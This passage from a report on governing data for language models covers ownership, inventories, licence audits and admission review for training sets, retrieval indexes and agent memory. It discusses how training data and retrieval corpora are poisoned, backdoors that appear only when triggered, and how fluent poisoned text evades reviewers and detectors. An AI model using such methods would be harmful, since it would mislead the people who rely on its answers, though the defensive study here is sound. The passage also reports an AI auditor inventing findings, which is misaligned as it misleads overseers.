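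Part of this advice is already dated. The agencies suggest adding clean training data to outnumber poisoned samples, if there are only a few of them. Later that year, backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues showed that extra clean text may help little. An organisation that had adopted the list in May would have needed someone to notice the new result and change its practice.

### The OWASP list

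In August, OWASP (2026), a community that publishes free software-security guidance, released a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Data and model poisoning ranks fifth, down from fourth in 2025. Vector and embedding weaknesses, which concern the index behind retrieval and memory, rank ninth, down from eighth. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, the poisoning entry now also covers attacks that subvert a model through fine-tuning, while the scope of the vector entry is unchanged.

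In the previous edition, OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* counts tampering with embedding data as poisoning, alongside tampering with training data. For the index, OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommends using a store that checks each user's permissions, strictly separating different groups' data, validating knowledge sources, and regularly auditing for hidden codes. These measures can still leave gaps. In an article produced with OWASP, SC Media notes that when several customers share a system, an attacker may be able to infer information about another customer's documents even with authentication in place.

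### What the controls take for granted

Suppose the insurer requires a signature on every new price list. The signature proves that a certain employee's key signed the file, but the software has to check a list of authorised signers to determine whether that employee may change prices. Someone must compile that list and remove people when they change jobs.

Access rules also depend on a classification. Ammann and colleagues point out that to restrict access, an organisation must define the permissions each user needs for each document. With 2,000 claims staff and 60,000 documents, the insurer has 120 million pairs of user and document. In practice, it would set permissions by job and document type, and someone would have to decide which jobs need which types.

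Software can fill some of these gaps by default. For instance, an assistant may inherit the permissions of the folders its documents come from. But then whoever set up the folders has decided who can see the data, perhaps years before anyone considered using a model to search them. In an article for the privacy association IAPP, Bryant warns that without classification labels and granular access controls, an AI assistant may inadvertently show some users highly confidential data.

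When a filter raises an alarm, someone must have the authority to act on it. NSA and its partners recommend that if a database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the organisation should abort the run and audit the database. Doing so can be expensive, and an engineer without clear authority may hesitate. For a searchable corpus, the difficulty may be the number of alarms. If a filter flagged 1% of the insurer's documents, someone would have 600 to review, which would take 50 hours at five minutes each. A security analyst could not tell from the text whether a repairer had really raised its prices. A claims manager could find out, but would need to receive the alarm and have the power to remove the document.

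Controls can also conflict. The agencies recommend an append-only database, in which nobody can alter or erase earlier entries, but acknowledge that older material may need deleting. Both aims are sensible, so someone has to choose between them for each dataset.

The agencies acknowledge that content credentials, signed records of a file's origin and edits, do not by themselves show whether content is true. Better records of a corpus have a similar limit. *ContextNest* (2026), which proposes a system for such records, explains that standard RAG has no built-in way to track authorship, control versions, detect tampering after ingestion or log which version informed an answer. A company that adds all of these will know exactly which two versions of a rule it holds, but a person still has to decide which one staff should follow.

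The agencies' deletion practice covers only hardware. Erasing a drive before disposal does not remove a passage from a live index, a note from an agent's memory or a summary saved elsewhere. SecureFlag's *Understanding GenAI Data Security Risks* (2026), another security company's summary, notes that many governance processes track the original record but not the embeddings, summaries and synthetic datasets made from it, which can remain after the original is gone.

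A system's memory may hold text that nobody decided to keep. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) argue in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that this is why most organisations have no retention rule for what their systems store in memory. They offer no survey to support "most", but the explanation is plausible, since a retention schedule usually starts from a list of records that people chose to create. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for governing companies' AI systems, sets out a minimum record for each memory: its owner, source, type, write authority, access scope, retention rule, correction history, expiry date and a reference for rolling it back. Software can log the source and corrections automatically, but a person has to assign the owner and choose the retention rule before software can apply it.

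### Slow changes and sudden ones

As a rule of thumb, the agencies suggest that gradual changes in a system's accuracy or inputs are more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic changes are more likely to be an attack.

A patient attacker can exploit this rule. Suppose a repairer charges £400 for a bumper and raises the price by 1.5% in each monthly price list it sends the insurer. No single increase stands out, but after two years the bumper costs about £572, or 43% more. To notice, the insurer would have to compare the latest list with the first one, or with other repairers' prices, and decide how large a gap justifies a phone call. A backdoor may cause no visible change.

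The rule can also mislead in the other direction. The agencies' examples of drift include a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres and a merger that changes who uses which data, both of which can happen overnight. The agencies present the rule as a matter of likelihood, and it is a reasonable first guess, but someone who knows the business well still has to check it.

### Failures that need no attacker

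Documents can go out of date without anyone changing them. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". A question about the deadline is almost equally similar to both versions, so a search by similarity alone cannot determine which one is in force. The same paper cites VersionRAG, a system that records how documents replace one another. It answered 90% of questions correctly on a test about document versions, against 58% for ordinary RAG. Technology can therefore solve much of this problem, provided that the new version reaches the system and someone has identified it as the old one's replacement.

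In March 2026, after press reports linked AI to outages on its shopping site, Amazon said that one recent incident involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon classed this as user error, unrelated to AI, and said its own systems had let the error spread more widely than they should have. AI's wider role in the outages is disputed. Fortune (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that an internal document prepared for a meeting had first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference no longer appeared by the time the meeting took place.

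Even on Amazon's account, hashes and signatures would have helped little if the wiki page was genuine but old. Regular checks for outdated data, which the agencies also recommend, might have caught it, but only if someone was responsible for that page. Amazon did not say who maintained the wiki or how long the advice had been wrong. The case is evidence that stale text can contribute to a serious incident, though it cannot show how often this happens.

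Duplicates can make an outdated document more influential. NSA and its partners discuss them as a problem in training, where repeated items skew what a model learns and near-copies are hard to detect. Duplicates can also distort retrieval. If the insurer's claims teams have saved last year's guidance in their own folders, a search for five passages might return four copies of the old rule and one of the new. An attacker would seek the same numerical advantage by planting four documents.

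Two further failures can occur even when the data is accurate. The first is that too many people can see it. An assessor's report containing a customer's medical details may be correct and current but stored in a folder that the whole company can open. The assistant makes this mistake worse because staff no longer need to know that the folder exists. The second is that an organisation may use text beyond its licence or original purpose. The insurer might have recorded its calls so that it could settle disputes, then fine-tuned a model on the transcripts without checking whether it was allowed to. Regulators have acted on this kind of problem. Darapaneni and colleagues describe the Italian data-protection authority's temporary order against ChatGPT in March 2023 as the first time a regulator applied purpose-limitation rules, designed for databases, to a generative service.

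OWASP's incident data gives some indication of how much trouble arises without an attack. According to Invicti, OWASP based three-quarters of the weighting for its 2026 list on a vote by practitioners and one quarter on recorded incidents, 6,639 of which were detailed enough to classify. Practitioners ranked misinformation (false or misleading output) near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone, which OWASP attributes to good defences keeping successful injections out of public databases. The figures suggest that practitioners underestimate ordinary wrong answers, but they do not measure stale or duplicated data, because misinformation also includes falsehoods that a model invents without relying on a bad document.

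### In fairness to the lists

The agencies' guidance is about data security and does not claim to be a complete governance programme, so none of this makes it defective. Beyond technical safeguards, NSA and its partners ask for continuing risk assessment, regular audits of training data, and "strong data governance practices" to keep metadata complete, accurate and secure. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, addresses defence contractors, owners of national security systems, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Many of these organisations probably already have classification schemes and officials with authority over data. A company that copies the list of controls without those arrangements gets less from it.

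OWASP likewise supplements its top ten with separate guides to AI data security, one of which covers classification, governance and lifecycle management. Its *General controls* also refers readers to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI across an organisation. FS-ISAC (2025), an industry group for sharing security information, defines data governance in its guide for financial firms as "processes, policies, roles, metrics, and standards". The security profession thus accepts most of the argument, and the mistake is to treat one of its checklists as the whole programme.

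### The case for a few good controls

One could object that a few well-run controls are worth more than a programme on paper. Software that rejects every file with the wrong hash does so whether or not a governance committee meets. A policy that names an owner for each corpus achieves nothing if the owners never look at their documents. Formal governance also takes time that a small team could spend on better checks. If three engineers run an assistant over forty manuals that they wrote themselves, they already know who can correct a page and would learn nothing new from a charter.

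Much of this objection is right. Darapaneni and colleagues describe companies that appoint stewards but give them no framework to enforce, which is the kind of paper programme the objector has in mind. But they also describe technical administrators with policy responsibilities they cannot fulfil, and a company that has only controls tends to put its technical staff in that position. For example, the engineer who maintains the filter ends up deciding which price list is valid because nobody else has.

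The three engineers do have governance, since each manual has an author who can correct or withdraw it, but they don't need to write much down. Their arrangement becomes fragile when one of them leaves, another department adds its documents, or the assistant starts to read customers' emails. Research reviewed in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Freeman et al., 2026) supports fitting the structure to the organisation, since Weber and colleagues showed in 2009 that the right form of data governance depends on its context.

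Governance arrangements can be light, as a plan at CERN illustrates. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes an assistant for the operators of one particle detector. It would search only sources that already belong to the experiment's official tools. Detector experts would give each new document a type, subject tags and a period of validity, and would retire a procedure or mark it obsolete when another replaced it. Operators would see each source's version and timestamp beside the answer, and a log would record changes to the corpus. These rules settle who admits a document, how long it counts as valid and what happens afterwards. The paper is a proposal, so it offers no evidence that the rules work in practice.

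There is little empirical evidence for either side of this dispute. There seems to be no published comparison of similar organisations in which some ran only technical controls and others also assigned owners and decision rights. The argument for governance rests mainly on what the controls need to work and on the failures they were not designed to stop. This shows that someone must make the decisions, but not how much formality each system needs.

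### The questions a programme must answer

Freeman et al. summarise Khatri and Brown's 2010 framework, which divides data governance into decisions about principles, quality, metadata, access and lifecycle, and assigns someone the right to decide in each area. The first five questions below apply those areas to training, retrieval and memory data. The rest arise because, even with security controls in place, people must still handle alarms, errors and advice that goes out of date.

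1. What may the organisation use this corpus or memory for, and who can approve a new use?
2. Who decides which source is authoritative, and which version applies when two disagree?
3. What must the organisation record about each item's origin, changes and licence, and who supplies the missing details?
4. Which people, tools and agents may read the content, and which may add to it or change it?
5. When does an item expire, who can withdraw it sooner, and which passages, embeddings, summaries, memories and models must they then deal with?
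6. Who receives an alarm, how quickly must they respond, and may they stop the system while they investigate?
7. How many good documents is the organisation willing to lose to a filter in order to keep out a bad one?
8. Who checks that people carry out these decisions, and who changes them when the business or the evidence changes?

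## Who should own each corpus and decide how it may be used?

The people who understand a document often do not store it, so data governance divides decisions about content among an owner, a steward, a technical custodian and the users.

### Roles and decisions

In its *Data ownership model* (2026), the British government treats ownership as accountability, not possession. A data owner is a senior person who is accountable for the meaning, quality and use of a body of data. Owners need authority and a good understanding of the business, but they don't need to know every record in detail. The steward has that detailed knowledge and handles day-to-day access requests, errors and deletions. The custodian is a technical specialist who stores and disposes of the data as the owner requires. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *Data Governance Roles Posters* describe the custodian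 as concerned with the "how" rather than the "why", and allow an outside supplier to fill the role.

Users may read a corpus for the purposes its owner has approved, and should report errors. With a language model, the users include the team that builds the assistant. If that team wants to train on a corpus it has so far only searched, it needs the owner's permission.

Applied to the insurer, the division might look like this:

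| Decision | Who makes it | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Admit a source | The owner | The steward checks it and the custodian loads it |
| Set its trust level | The owner, on the steward's advice | The custodian enters it in the search settings |
| Permit a use | The owner | The team that asked for the use keeps to its conditions |
| Grant an exception | The owner, with a written reason and an end date | The steward ends it on time |
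| Order removal | The owner, though the steward may suspend content at once | The custodian removes the content and its copies |

The steward's power to suspend matters because a senior owner may take days to reply. Owners can also have conflicts of interest. A manager who negotiated a deal with a repairer may be slow to doubt its price list, so someone else should review exceptions that favour that repairer.

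Assigning each duty to someone matters more than job titles. Data.NSW's (2024) toolkit for public bodies in New South Wales describes functions instead of traditional titles so that each agency can divide them in its own way. In a small firm, one person might be both owner and steward.

### Why the index team is often the wrong owner

Ownership of an index tends to fall to the engineers who run it, because they already have the list of documents and can delete any of them. *Data ownership model* assigns ownership to the business instead of the technology department. Settling a doubt about a price list, like settling a filter alarm, takes someone who knows the repairers. The index also mixes policy wordings, medical reports and paint prices, and no single engineering team can judge them all.

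A search team may also have an incentive to keep documents it should withdraw. If managers judge the team by how many questions the assistant answers, every document it withdraws counts against the team.

The index team should still own the service. For data platforms, the British guidance recommends a separate product or service owner, who is responsible for how the platform runs and who uses it, within conditions set by the owners of the source data. At the insurer, this person would choose the embedding model and the chunk length. Content owners need to know about these choices because they can affect meaning. For example, a badly placed break may separate a rule from its exception.

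Where the engineers wrote the content themselves, as with the forty manuals described earlier, they are the natural owners.

### The inventory

An organisation needs a record of its corpora before it can assign owners to them. *Data ownership model* requires public bodies to keep a central register of their critical data, with the names of owners and stewards. A register for language-model systems needs more fields, because several systems may use the same content, and that content may be trustworthy on one subject but not on another.

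The insurer's index needs several entries because its documents have different owners and expiry dates. The table shows one of these entries, for repairers' price lists, along with entries for the training transcripts and the assistant's memory.

| Field | Training transcripts | Repairers' price lists | Assistant's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 40,000 recorded conversations between staff and customers | Monthly emails from approved repairers | Notes the assistant saves during work with 2,000 staff |
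| Owner | Director of claims | Head of the repair network | Head of claims operations |
| Purpose | Teaching tone and working method, not facts about cover | Checking repair estimates | Continuing open cases and remembering preferences |
| Licence or right of use | Recorded to settle disputes; right to train on them unconfirmed | Supplier contracts allow indexing for internal use | Internal, but notes may repeat licensed text |
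| Sensitivity | High: injuries, bank details | Medium: commercial terms | High: details of open cases |
| Trust level | Mixed: customers wrote half of it | High for what a repairer charges, low for anything else | Low: check against the claim file |
| Last validation | May 2025, on a sample of 400 | 1 December 2026 | Never |
| Expiry | Review before the next training run | 45 days after issue | 90 days after a case closes |
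| Systems that use it | The fine-tuned model and anything built on it | Claims assistant, fraud screening | Claims assistant |

The entries show that the director of claims still has to establish whether the firm may train on the transcripts, and that nobody has ever checked the memory. Recording "unknown" is more useful than a plausible guess. *IndustryLLM* (2026), which describes a model for industrial procurement, is a good example because its table of training sources has a column for missing information. For about 10 billion tokens of the company's own commercial data, the column lists the date range, product categories and cleaning methods as missing, among other details.

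The purpose and trust fields limit each other. A price list is good evidence of what a repairer charges, but not of whether the charge is fair or the repair necessary. If the insurer gave the list a single high trust score, the assistant might also rely on a line in it about when inspections are unnecessary.

Sensitivity labels need care because companies designed them for human readers. *Managing Data Governance Risks Of Agentic AI* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that a salesperson may safely open a confidential document that would be unsuitable for an agent with access to thousands of other customers' records. The agent could use those records in ways the customers' contracts forbid, even without displaying them.

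An inventory entry describes a whole collection, not the history of each item in it. *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD* (2026) similarly notes that data cards, which are short summaries of a dataset, do not record where a single picture came from or who altered it. That history is hard to reconstruct later. *OriginBlame* (2026), which presents a tool for tracking individual training records, lists among its limitations that users cannot add provenance to datasets they already have. When a price list arrives, the insurer should therefore record who sent it, or it will have no basis for the source weights described earlier.

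### Documentation for datasets

Content from outside should arrive with most of these fields already filled in. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) summarises two of the several formats that researchers have proposed for this. Data statements (Bender and Friedman, 2018) cover the reasons for selecting the texts, the language variety they use, and their speakers and annotators. Datasheets (Gebru and colleagues) cover a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance.

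Both are written in prose, which software cannot easily check. Croissant, a newer format, puts such details into fields a program can read. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, made Croissant's fields on responsible use compulsory for dataset submissions in 2026.

A bill of materials lists the parts of a finished product. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) traces the idea from manufacturing to software, where the list shows which outside components a program contains. The version for machine learning adds datasets, base models and their licences, usually in a standard format, SPDX or CycloneDX. If researchers find poisoned data in a public dataset, a company with complete lists can look up which of its models used that dataset.

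### What audits found missing

Mahari and colleagues checked more than 1,800 fine-tuning datasets in 2023 and found that popular hosting sites gave no licence for over 70% of them. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, listed 66% of the licences they analysed there under a different category of permitted use from the one the dataset's author had chosen, often a more permissive one. By searching papers and code repositories by hand, the researchers found many of the missing licences and reduced the share of datasets without one from 72% to 30%.

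Larger audits in 2026 found similar gaps. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) counted 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found a named training dataset for 7.1% of them. They also examined 1,015 datasets labelled with permissive licences, which allow almost any reuse provided that the licence text and copyright notices accompany the data. The full licence text was missing from 96.5% of these datasets.

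In *Don't Trust the Label*, the same team (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) then traced licences along 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one item had no declared licence. Where every item had one, permissive terms lasted to the end of the chain 95.1% of the time, but each type of licence with stronger conditions, such as a ban on commercial use, lasted less than 7% of the time.

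One of their examples, the model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, bears directly on retrieval because many developers use it to compute embeddings. It has a permissive licence label and appears in 1,656 applications. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence and three require anything derived from them to keep the same terms. A missing licence creates legal uncertainty but doesn't prove that anyone has broken the law. The chains also cover only models with declared training data, which may be better or worse documented than the rest. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite licence had been trained on a dataset with none, so a reviewer who knows those few datasets can catch most such cases.

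Bills of materials are no more complete than the pages they draw on. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated them automatically for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The average score was 54 out of 100, which overstates their completeness because up to 20 of those points came from basic identifying fields that every file contained. Only 39% listed a dataset, though this is far above the 7.1% in the wider audit, probably because people document popular models better.

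Academic papers do better on some documentation fields. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) looked for 30 fields in 602 papers about datasets, most of them widely downloaded, and found 64% of the fields on average. Nearly every paper listed the dataset's creators, but fewer than a quarter gave the data's collection date, and an owner can hardly set an expiry date without it. A language model labelled 500 of the papers with no human check, so the average is approximate.

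The same project suggests that a model could help fill in an inventory. When 22 annotators checked a model's draft entries for the other 102 papers, 83% of their ratings marked the draft fully correct. People found some fields ambiguous too. On "publisher", the annotators agreed slightly less often than chance would predict, because the definition left it unclear whether the field meant the hosting site, the conference or the authors' employer. The insurer would have the same trouble with "source" unless it specified whether that means the repairer who wrote a price list or the employee who uploaded it.

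A completed documentation field can still be wrong. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) reports two datasets whose descriptions implied that native speakers had written the text, although their methods sections contradicted this. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) reports that developers build many fine-tuning datasets from one another and leave most of the links undocumented, so an accurate label on the latest dataset may reveal little about the datasets it was built from.

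### Owners who leave and drives nobody owns

For planned departures, *Data ownership model* recommends naming a successor early, holding a full handover, updating the register and telling the chief data officer. It also recommends reviewing ownership every year. These steps work less well when an owner leaves suddenly, and without a rule for that case, the custodian becomes the owner by default. The insurer could attach ownership to a post as well as a person, and pass it to the post-holder's manager until a replacement arrives. Meanwhile, existing uses could continue, but nobody should admit new sources or approve new uses.

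Shared drives are harder because they may never have had an owner. Suppose the insurer's index includes 9,000 documents from an old drive that no department claims. Assigning them all to one manager would fill the owner field without adding any knowledge of the documents. The search logs are a better place to start because they show which documents the assistant retrieves and which teams' questions bring them up. The insurer can ask those teams to take ownership of the documents they rely on by a set date, after which the custodian removes the rest from the index but leaves the files on the drive. The assistant will lose some useful pages, but it will no longer draw on thousands that nobody will vouch for. Mayer Brown observes that weak governance does limited harm while people can read only so much, but much more once agents search everything.

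### Purchased data and the public web

Under *Data ownership model*, an organisation that receives data from a third party owns its copy and is responsible for that copy's quality and use, while the sender keeps control of the original. For example, if the insurer buys a guide to used-car values, one of its managers must own that copy.

The manager's first task is to read the contract. Mayer Brown warns that a clause allowing employees to use information does not necessarily permit a company to index it, retrieve it for a model, keep it in an agent's memory or let an agent process it unsupervised. The insurer may have permission for some of these uses and not others, so the licence field should list them separately. If the contract does not mention them, it is safer to ask the seller before loading the data.

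Text from the public web also needs an internal owner, because being free to read a page does not settle whether one may copy it or train on it. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) searched a large public dataset of captioned images for owners' refusals in several places, including copyright notices, watermarks and image metadata. Each check found a largely different set of refusals, so a company that makes only one will miss most of them. The study recommends that datasets include the address of each sample's source page, which would let a later owner of the corpus check for refusals again.

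A permissive licence offers little protection if the person who applied it had no right to grant it. Jewitt and colleagues cite Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library. The collection circulated under a permissive licence until a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

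### A provider that discloses little

The insurer can document its own transcripts, but not the text that its provider used to train the underlying model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose. They averaged 31% for disclosing how they acquired training data and 15% for disclosing its basic properties, such as size and mix of languages. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored zero on those properties. IBM scored 100% on both, so full disclosure is possible, at least for a company that sells mainly to other businesses.

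The average score across all topics fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may reflect a harder test, since the researchers replaced more than half of the indicators and tightened others. The 2025 scores describe models that were current in May of that year.

Jewitt and colleagues sensibly advise treating undeclared training data as a warning sign, but this does little to help a buyer choose between leading providers, since most of them disclose so little. The insurer can still list the model in its inventory, name a manager who answers for the decision to use it, and write "unknown" where the provider gives no answer. That manager can ask for better terms at renewal and keep the model away from tasks where a hidden fault would do serious damage. European law now requires a public summary of training content, and *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content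 for GPAI models* (2026) provides a checklist for judging these summaries, which includes whether they give the specific versions of private datasets.

### Central or local ownership

An organisation can give ownership of all its content to one central office, or divide ownership among the business areas (often called domains) that produce and use the content. The main argument for domain ownership is that domains know their content better. The insurer's repair managers can spot an absurd price in seconds, while a central office would have to ask them. Domains can also act faster, and agents can work within one domain's data. TechTarget's *How agentic AI governance tackles data, security challenges* describes how the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota stores its data centrally but organises it by domain, so that an agent does not need access to the whole database.

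The case for a central office is strongest where content from several domains is combined. Trust levels must mean the same thing everywhere, because a search system compares them directly. If every department rates its own documents as highly reliable, the ratings carry no information. Combining data also creates a problem that no single domain's owner can see. Mayer Brown gives the example of old prices, purchasing records and emails that reveal little separately but together let an agent infer a company's negotiating strategy. Someone also has to resolve contradictions between different domains' documents. For a small organisation, a single office may also be cheaper.

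For a company of the insurer's size, these arguments favour letting departments own their content while a central office keeps the inventory, defines the trust levels, settles disputes and approves uses that combine several departments' data. *Data ownership model* describes a similar arrangement, in which "enterprise data owners" set common rules for shared data but are not necessarily responsible for its accuracy when others hold it. There is little evidence for any of these arrangements. The university's account comes from its own chief data officer and includes no measurements, and there seems to be no published comparison of error rates under central and local ownership.

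## What review should content pass before a model may use it?

An owner approves a source before looking at the content it sends. Admission review covers the checks and approvals after that decision and before a model can use the content. Researchers have largely neglected this stage, and Xu and colleagues found only four defences for it. An organisation designing a review therefore has to draw on official guidance, a few experiments, and evidence from other kinds of inspection.

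### From approval to release

The review steps work best in a fixed order, because the early ones take little effort and the later ones depend on them. For example, a claims manager wastes time reading a price list closely if the repairer never sent it.

| Step | Fine-tuning set | Live document feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Approve the source | Once per dataset, for a stated training run | Once per sender, with a renewal date |
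| 2. Verify integrity and origin | Compare the whole set with the supplier's hashes and freeze that version | Check each item's sender and signature on arrival |
| 3. Hold it apart | In storage the training program cannot read, for weeks if necessary | In a queue outside the index, for minutes or hours |
| 4. Run automated checks | Across the whole set, including a search for repeated phrases | On each item, against the version it replaces |
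| 5. Send risky items to a person | Everything the checks flag, plus a sample | Everything the checks flag, plus items from high-risk senders |
| 6. Test the model's answers | Train a trial model and compare it with the current one | Ask questions about the new item, with and without it |
| 7. Sign off | The owner approves the set and its use | The owner approves a rule for routine items and signs for the rest |
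| 8. Release in stages | A few users first, with the old model still available | One team first, then everyone |

The columns differ because a mistake is harder to undo in a trained model than in an index. The insurer can reasonably spend weeks reviewing its 40,000 transcripts, but if it reviews a new price list slowly, staff keep working from the old one.

Sampling is also more useful for the training set than for the index. The insurer's last validation covered 400 transcripts, 1% of the total. If an attacker had planted 250 poisoned transcripts, that sample would have had a 92% chance of including at least one. If five of the 60,000 indexed documents are poisoned, a 1% sample has only a 5% chance of including any, and the reviewer must still recognise a poisoned document if one is sampled.

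### Checking origin and holding content apart

NSA and its partners advise organisations to check a dataset before taking it in, store nothing suspicious, and sign the version they accept. They recommend that organisations without the resources for such checks avoid web-crawled data until better trust infrastructure exists.

A list of approved documents is one of the simplest origin checks. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested one on a system that answers questions about UK building rules. With no defence, five poisoned passages per question produced the attacker's answer to 33 of 150 questions. A filter that withheld the text of any unlisted document caused no measurable loss of accuracy on clean questions, although one variant lost 32 percentage points. Checking the finished answers against their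 sources made the system refuse 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions and lowered accuracy on clean ones by as much as 74 points.

Like a hash or a signature, such a list does not show that the content is correct. A false amendment passes if someone has registered it, while a genuine one is blocked if nobody has. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of government systems in which an insider with valid signing credentials was as successful against origin checks alone as against no defence. Content checks are therefore necessary even for trusted senders.

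New content should stay out of the index until it passes review, because filtering it after indexing can still let its wording through. During indexing, the software tested by He uses a language model to write short descriptions of the things each document mentions and how they are related. When the experiment left a legitimate amendment off the approved list, the filter withheld the amendment's text, but its wording still reached the answering model through those descriptions on 14 of the 16 questions where this could be measured. Poisoned content reached the model the same way.

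Reviewing content before a model can use it delays clean items too. Xu, Zhou and colleagues measured this trade-off by feeding poisoned and clean posts into a live index while a backlog slowed the checks. With no checks, the system retrieved poison a median of 49 times. Showing new items at once and checking them later reduced this to 34. Adding a deadline, after which the system hid any item still unchecked, reduced it to 7. Checking every item before showing it reduced it to zero, but clean items took 6.3 seconds to appear instead of a few thousandths of a second.

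Human review takes hours, but a monthly price list can wait that long, so the insurer should check the list before the model uses it. The deadline suits content that loses its value quickly, such as a warning about a fraud in progress.

### Testing the answers

Before releasing a new document, the steward can add it to a copy of the index and compare the assistant's answers with and without it. A repairer's new price list should change only the answers about that repairer's prices, such as the price of a bumper. If it also changes the answer about when a repair needs an inspection, someone should find out why.

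General test questions are likely to miss a targeted attack. In the live-index experiment, the system retrieved the poison for 75% to 88% of the questions the attacker had targeted, 12% to 38% of other questions on the same topic, and none of 40 unrelated questions. The steward should therefore base some test questions on the document itself, especially on any figure or rule it changes.

The tests need to count refusals as well as errors, or a system that has stopped answering will look safe. Tone is little help in spotting a wrong answer. In He's experiment, poisoning the building rules cut accuracy by 21.6 percentage points but cut the share of strongly assertive answers by only 4.3. Answer tests are weaker still for a fine-tuned model because a backdoor shows only when its trigger appears, so more of the protection has to come from the earlier steps.

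The sign-off should record the exact version of the content, the checks it passed and any conditions on its use. Releasing the content to one claims team first limits the harm if the tests missed something, as long as the team knows what is new and how to report a problem.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that five of the insurer's 60,000 documents are poisoned. An automated check catches 95% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. On average, it will produce:

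Real alarms: 0.95 × 5 = 4.75

False alarms: 0.01 × 59,995 ≈ 600

Share of alarms that are real: 4.75 / (4.75 + 600) ≈ 0.8%

Fewer than one in 100 flags is correct. Reviewing them all takes about 100 hours at ten minutes each, which allows time to call the supplier. For half the flags to be correct, the check could wrongly flag no more than about one in 12,600 sound documents.

Published tests can hide this problem because so many of their samples are poisoned. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) tested its detector on sets of 100 samples, about 15 of them poisoned. With that mixture, 94% of the alarms from the insurer's check would be real, even though the check would be no better at detecting poison.

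The assumed error rates are also optimistic. A detector built by Xu, Zhou and colleagues wrongly rejected 65 of 320 clean items, or about 20%. It caught 125 of 128 items poisoned by the method it was designed for, but only 4 of 64 poisoned in another way. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the insurer would have to clear 12,000 sound documents, which would take about 2,000 hours.

Sorting documents by risk reduces the review load. Suppose that 48,000 of them are the insurer's own policy wordings and guidance, with hashes that match the approved originals, and 12,000 come from outside. Of the outside documents, 2,000 set a price, a limit or payment details. For the table, suppose also that all five poisoned documents came from outside and that four of them are among these 2,000.

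| Documents checked | Poisoned among them | Sound documents flagged | Share of flags that are real | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60,000 | 5 | 600 | 0.8% | 101 |
| The 12,000 from outside | 5 | 120 | 3.8% | 21 |
| The 2,000 that set prices, limits or payment details | 4 | 20 | 16% | 4 |

The narrowest check does not cover the fifth poisoned document. Even the middle row depends on the assumption that no employee has tampered with internal guidance and then had it approved. The insurer might reasonably check all 12,000 outside documents, starting with the 2,000 that could cost it the most.

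This is the one-time work of clearing the existing index. If 300 outside documents then arrive each day, the same check flags about three, which take half an hour to review.

### What human reviewers miss

Someone who reviews 600 flagged documents will find almost nothing wrong with them, and people often miss targets that are rare. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets in visual searches when targets appear 10% of the time or less. The paper cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. If the insurer's reviewer missed 40% of the poisoned documents among those flagged, the whole process would catch fewer than three of the five poisoned documents.

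The same paper describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets. It added short bursts of searches with many targets and told people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms. The insurer could do something similar by adding known false documents to the queue and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they had missed. All this evidence comes from searching images, and checking a price with a supplier may be less error-prone.

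Reading for suspicious text does little to catch fluently written poisoned documents. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten people with experience in language-processing research rated 600 documents. They flagged 83% and 57% of the documents from two older attacks that produce clumsy text. For a newer, fluent attack, they flagged only 14.7%, compared with 7.3% of sound documents, and that difference could be due to chance. The raters judged how plausible each document seemed, not whether it was true. A reviewer at the insurer should therefore spend the ten minutes confirming the new price independently rather than rereading the list for odd phrases.

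### Language models as reviewers

A model can read every document, but its findings need checking too. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted typing errors, reversed claims and absurd phrases in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. In the first two rounds, it found 21 of 36 alterations, including only half of the reversed claims, which most resemble real poison. In a third round, with 48 papers in six batches, it found 4 of 144 and reported others that were not in the papers, such as a "telepathic squirrel".

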